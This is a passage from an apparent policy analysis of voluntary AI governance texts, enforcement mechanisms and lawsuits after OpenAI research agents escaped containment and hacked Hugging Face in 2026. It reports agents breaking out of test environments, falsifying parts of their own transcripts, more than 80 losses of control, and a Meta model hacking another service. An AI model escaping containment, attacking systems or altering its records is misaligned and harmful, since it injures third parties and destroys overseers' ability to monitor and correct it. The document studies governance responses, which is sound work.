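| OECD Recommendation | OpenAI, as an AI actor | Manage risks during testing too | Who should stop the agents |
| OECD due diligence guidance | OpenAI, as the likely cause of the harm | Stop the harm and help to remedy it | How much remedy Hugging Face should get |
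| UNESCO Recommendation | The US government and OpenAI | Monitor systems at every stage, and keep someone responsible | Which person at OpenAI |
| UN resolution 78/265 | The US government and OpenAI | Promote testing, and follow the law | How to test safely |
| Hiroshima Code | OpenAI, which reports under it | Test in secure environments and share information about incidents | How secure, and how soon |
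| Bletchley Declaration | OpenAI, as a frontier developer | Make its models safe | By what means |
| Seoul commitments | OpenAI, as a signatory | Keep severe risks below its own thresholds, or stop | Whether the research model had crossed one |
| White House pledges of 2023 | OpenAI, as a signatory | Test models before release and protect unreleased weights | How to contain a model under test |

Under nearly every text, the safety duty falls on OpenAI, whether the text assigns duties by role or by ability to act. The texts give much weaker guidance on what the company should have done.

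The Hiroshima Code fits this case best because it explicitly calls for secure test environments. Although this clause is relatively precise, it sets no minimum standard. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had complied until the agents got out, because it had isolated them and believed the isolation would hold.

OpenAI's conduct after the break-in fits the OECD guidance better than its conduct before it. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed training other frontier models, which is close to the pause the guidance recommends. But OpenAI's internal repairs do not give Hugging Face a remedy.

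The OECD's traceability rule, like any duty to keep records, is of limited use if the system under investigation can alter them. OpenAI had detailed records of the agents' actions, and the investigators relied on more than a thousand of them. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

The Chinese, Singaporean, Japanese, British and Australian texts had little practical bearing on a test at an American company. Under Singapore's rule for agents, OpenAI would have been accountable as the agents' deployer, even though no employee had ordered the attack. Japan's guidelines would have given it duties as a developer and possibly as a business user. British regulators could have found it harder to decide which of them was responsible for a model with no customers.

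The voluntary government review under Trump's June order would not have helped either. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), officials had until 1 August to design the review, so the break-in came too early for it. The main model involved was also not meant for release.

### What the later texts would change

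In the Call for Control, leaders asked for testing before deployment. This would miss a model that never leaves the company, unless "deployment" includes internal use. Their request for shared reporting of serious incidents would be more relevant, because an early warning could help other platforms protect themselves.

The White House accord addresses the July accident more directly. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes its promise on unintended hacking, which covers training as well as use, so a company couldn't reply that its model was only a research project. If the accord's internal team had existed and received the report from late May, the team might have connected that report with the July outage before the tests resumed.

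This would depend on how the company designed its controls, which the accord leaves mostly to the signatories. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that how to address the risks "is still under discussion".

The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Declaration would have helped little by themselves. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and began to do so on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had started, but it did not understand early enough what its agents were doing. The declaration is weaker on monitoring than on shutdown. Developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring, and the monitoring concerns new capabilities, which may not include an agent's contact with outside systems.

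A strict reporting deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the link might also have made little difference, because the company disclosed its involvement a day later. The "precursor signals" in the Paris text could include what OpenAI's staff saw in May, but someone would still have had to realise at the time that these were signs of serious danger.

Responsibility for a similar incident at Meta would be harder to assign. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's service. Under the accord, Meta is responsible for "its own technology", but the model gained access because an outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test.

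Both the accord and the Paris Declaration rely more on outside evaluators than most earlier texts did, but neither gives evaluators a specific duty to contain the models they test. The OECD Recommendation arguably covers evaluators better, because its definition of an AI actor is broad enough to include a firm that tests a model for someone else. On that reading, Irregular would have had its own duty to manage the risk, according to its role and ability to act.

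## What enforces a non-binding text

At least eight non-binding texts applied to OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and none of them allowed anyone to fine the company. California and a nonprofit have still sued OpenAI over the attack, and Alabama has sent it a subpoena. This pressure came from laws and officials outside the texts, and soft law usually depends on other institutions for enforcement.

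### Seven mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the mechanisms by how hard it is for a violator to ignore them.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | What it costs a violator | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone who knows the facts | Embarrassment, perhaps lost customers | Every published text |
| Self-reporting | The organisation itself | Removal from a list | Hiroshima Code, Seoul commitments, White House pledges of 2023 |
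| Review by other states | Member governments | Criticism from other governments | OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, Global Digital Compact |
| Complaint bodies | Individuals, unions, campaign groups | A critical public statement | OECD due diligence guidance, through National Contact Points |
| Independent audit | Usually the company that hires the auditor | Repairs, and a bad report if anyone publishes it | White House accord, and more weakly the Paris Declaration |
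| Public procurement | The public body that is buying | A lost contract | UNESCO Recommendation, some national guidance |
| Regulators and courts | Regulators, attorneys general, some private plaintiffs | Orders, fines, compensation | China's Safety Framework, UK principles, and public promises under deception law |

The cost of bad publicity is hard to predict. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported in August that the crisis was costing OpenAI millions. But the public was reacting to a spectacular break-in, and few people probably knew that the Hiroshima Code calls for secure testing. A developer that leaves out a safety report is unlikely to attract press coverage.

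Companies face almost no consequences for failing to self-report. Meta and xAI have filed no Hiroshima report, and the only consequence has been that they are not listed on a webpage. Self-reporting has an advantage over publicity because companies that do report put their claims in writing, so a regulator or plaintiff can later compare those claims with the facts.

Review by other states puts pressure on governments but affects developers only indirectly. A complaint body gives an injured person a formal way to challenge a company, although one such body took four years to publish its finding against Uber.

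An auditor can see inside the company, which a complaint body usually can't, but the company normally chooses and pays the auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, warns that careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly. An audit that only the board reads may also put less pressure on a company than a public finding by a National Contact Point. Legislators can remove some of these weaknesses. Faveri and colleagues explain that New York City prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit within the past year.

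Procurement is part of what Faveri and colleagues call the "power of the purse". A health ministry could require every bidder for an X-ray program to follow a voluntary framework, and a foreign developer would have to comply or lose the sale. The ministry needs no new law for this. But it can pressure only companies that want its business, and it has little leverage if only one company sells a suitable product.

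Regulators and courts can compel a company to act only when they have a law to apply. A voluntary text can influence them if legislators turn its content into law or if existing law gives a company's promises some legal effect.

### The EU wrote much of its ethics guidelines into law

In April 2019, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements. Most of them have a counterpart in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants:

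| Guidelines of 2019 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of data, with privacy left mostly to existing law |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers, and automatic logs |
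| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, quality management and fines |

The Act's preamble refers to the guidelines, so the influence is easier to show here than with China's labelling rules. The guidelines did not name a party for each duty or set fines, and the legislators added both. For most breaches, the fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

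The EU has been slow to turn its voluntary guidelines into binding law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models in August 2026. But the EU has deferred the main duties for high-risk systems, and Rost reports backstop deadlines as late as the end of 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines. He also notes that 14 of the 27 member states had not designated any national authority by the deadline, and a binding duty that no authority enforces may change little more than a voluntary one.

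### California made safety frameworks compulsory

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made this a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Act's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

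- publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds and protects its model weights
- follow its own framework
- publish any significant change within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

The Act also protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue to collect its fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

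The second duty changes the most, because a company that ignores its own threshold now breaks the law in California rather than just a promise made under the Seoul commitments. But the company still chooses the threshold and can raise it, as long as it publishes its reasons. As Rost points out, the Act covers reporting and gives no one authority to decide whether a company may deploy a model. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

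The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap in the Act, because an attack that injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity test may not count as a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

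### State laws that reward companies for following NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an American federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups its advice under four functions:

1. **Govern:** decide who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks.
2. **Map:** work out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm.
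3. **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
4. **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and respond to them.

NIST cannot punish an organisation for ignoring the framework, but some states give organisations a legal reason to follow it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company can defend itself if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Fines for violations that the company cannot correct range from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

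Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The legislature then postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, and Faveri and colleagues describe a task force working on changes to it. The 2024 text therefore illustrates how such a defence can work, but it may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

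This form of hardening keeps the framework voluntary, and a company can still choose another way to meet its duties. It also gives NIST unusual influence. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so if the agency weakened its advice, the defence would become easier to use without any vote in Texas.

### How a public promise can matter in court

A company's promises can have legal consequences even without a signed contract. American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, including misleading consumers about something that affects their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission has used this law since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. No law had required most of these companies to make those promises, but customers could rely on them once they were made.

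The same reasoning can apply to AI safety. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every dangerous model on computers with no internet connection, and an investigation finds that it often left them connected. A court could hold the developer responsible for the false statement even if no law required isolated tests. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" is much harder to use in court, because a judge would probably see it as vague self-praise that no customer could check.

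Deception law penalises precise promises more than vague ones, and a company that says nothing faces the least risk. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove deadlines and numbers from future pledges. California's Act limits this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

A promise can also serve as evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant was as careful as a reasonable company would have been in its position. A plaintiff could point out that OpenAI and its competitors had all endorsed testing for cyberattacks, which would make it hard to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had followed the same texts. Neither argument would settle the case, because a whole industry can be careless and a company's internal rules can be stricter than the law.

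### What California alleges against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares.

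California's case against OpenAI depends heavily on what the company had said about itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

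OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The reply is more relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care than to the alleged deception. If every developer struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others, but a statement that its tests were secure could still have been misleading.

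The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted 100,000 misled customers instead, they would total $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change the company's practices. The order could matter more than the money, because a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it.

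The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, whether its tests were a public nuisance, or what the company would have to change. A settlement could leave all three undecided.

### Other cases, including one against slowing down

On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer-crime law. LASST also cites a California statute, in effect since January 2026, that stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. UNESCO and China's ethical norms set out a similar idea in 2021, but without legal force. OpenAI considers the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI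 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). The statute removes only one defence, so LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

On 12 November four more nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian health database and the false murder tip to police in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that they quote the executives' warnings of catastrophe. When the article appeared, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. A freeze would be far more drastic than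 an order to secure a test, and a judge may well prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

The plaintiffs in an earlier case take the opposite position. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action in federal court on 18 September. They allege that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow improvements to their models. Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, as of 3 October, the court had not certified a class, meaning it had not allowed the four to sue on behalf of other subscribers. Whether any such agreement existed is also undecided.

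Even if the subscribers lose, their case shows a legal risk in joint safety pledges. Competitors that agree on a common limit may make everyone safer, but they are also agreeing to compete less. A company could cite this risk to avoid a limit it doesn't want. A limit set by law would remove most of the risk, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another.

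State officials have many other ways to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance among the claims, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. These cases mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Alabama's subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), concerns the Hugging Face attack. A company that persuades the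 White House to rely on pledges can therefore still face investigations and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

### Are ethics texts window dressing?

Critics doubted voluntary AI ethics long before these lawsuits. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were using ethics as an alternative to law. He wanted ethical frameworks to include outside participation and independent oversight, and to explain how they relate to existing law.

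In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition and proven ways of putting principles into practice, and can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers have no real equivalents, so he doubted that principles would work as well for them. Luke Munn was harsher in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "isolated" he meant that engineers study and work in places that largely ignore ethics.

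Defenders of soft law reply that it spreads norms and prepares legislation. A principle gives officials in different countries a common vocabulary, and a voluntary test shows legislators what is practical before they make it compulsory. The EU's guidelines support this reply particularly well because one of the experts who wrote them had dismissed them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that the expert group had dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wanted to rule out the scoring of citizens by the state, among other uses, and the AI Act now bans social scoring.

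If the critics are right, we would expect companies to keep the easy promises and neglect or rewrite the others. The evidence mostly fits this. Companies scored well on marking AI-generated content and badly on showing that they protect model weights, although a company can have good security without describing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both made parts of their safety frameworks more flexible as competition increased. But most of the leading developers published frameworks after Seoul, which is more than we would expect if the commitments were "toothless".

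Whether soft law delays legislation is harder to test, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would have passed without it. Britain and Australia both kept voluntary guidance and postponed binding rules, but both also had other reasons for the delay, such as Britain's wish to stay in line with the Trump administration. Law followed voluntary texts within about five years in the EU and sixteen months in California. The American pledges of 2023 were also supposed to lead to new laws, but Congress has passed none to replace them.

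The critics therefore seem right about what most of these texts achieve by themselves, but wrong to treat this as the texts' only effect. Soft law provided useful wording and working examples to legislators who already wanted to act, but there is little sign that it persuaded reluctant ones.

### A rating of six ways to govern AI

In April 2026 Rost applied a more systematic test to voluntary commitments, including the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks. He rated them on six criteria from political theory, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. The table compares them with two of his other five cases, the AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI:

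| Criterion | What it asks | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Are decisions justified in terms that those affected could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see the conduct, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
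| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Does oversight survive if one part fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost judges that voluntary commitments fail on four criteria, more than any other case, mainly because developers define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The FDA does better on accountability because it can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it.

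Some of these ratings are debatable. Rost overstates the problem when he describes self-reporting "with no external verification" as the only accountability mechanism for voluntary commitments. Outside evaluators such as METR had tested some models before release, although only with the developers' permission. His rating for corrigibility may be too generous. No outsider can stop a developer under these commitments, and he accepts that a reviewer could rate this as failing. He gives a failing rating to Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't block a model either.

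The White House accord came five months after Rost's paper. The accord's external auditor might improve the accountability rating slightly, but the accord still lacks an independent body that can demand reasons and impose consequences. The court in San Francisco could do both in OpenAI's case, though it would be enforcing California law.
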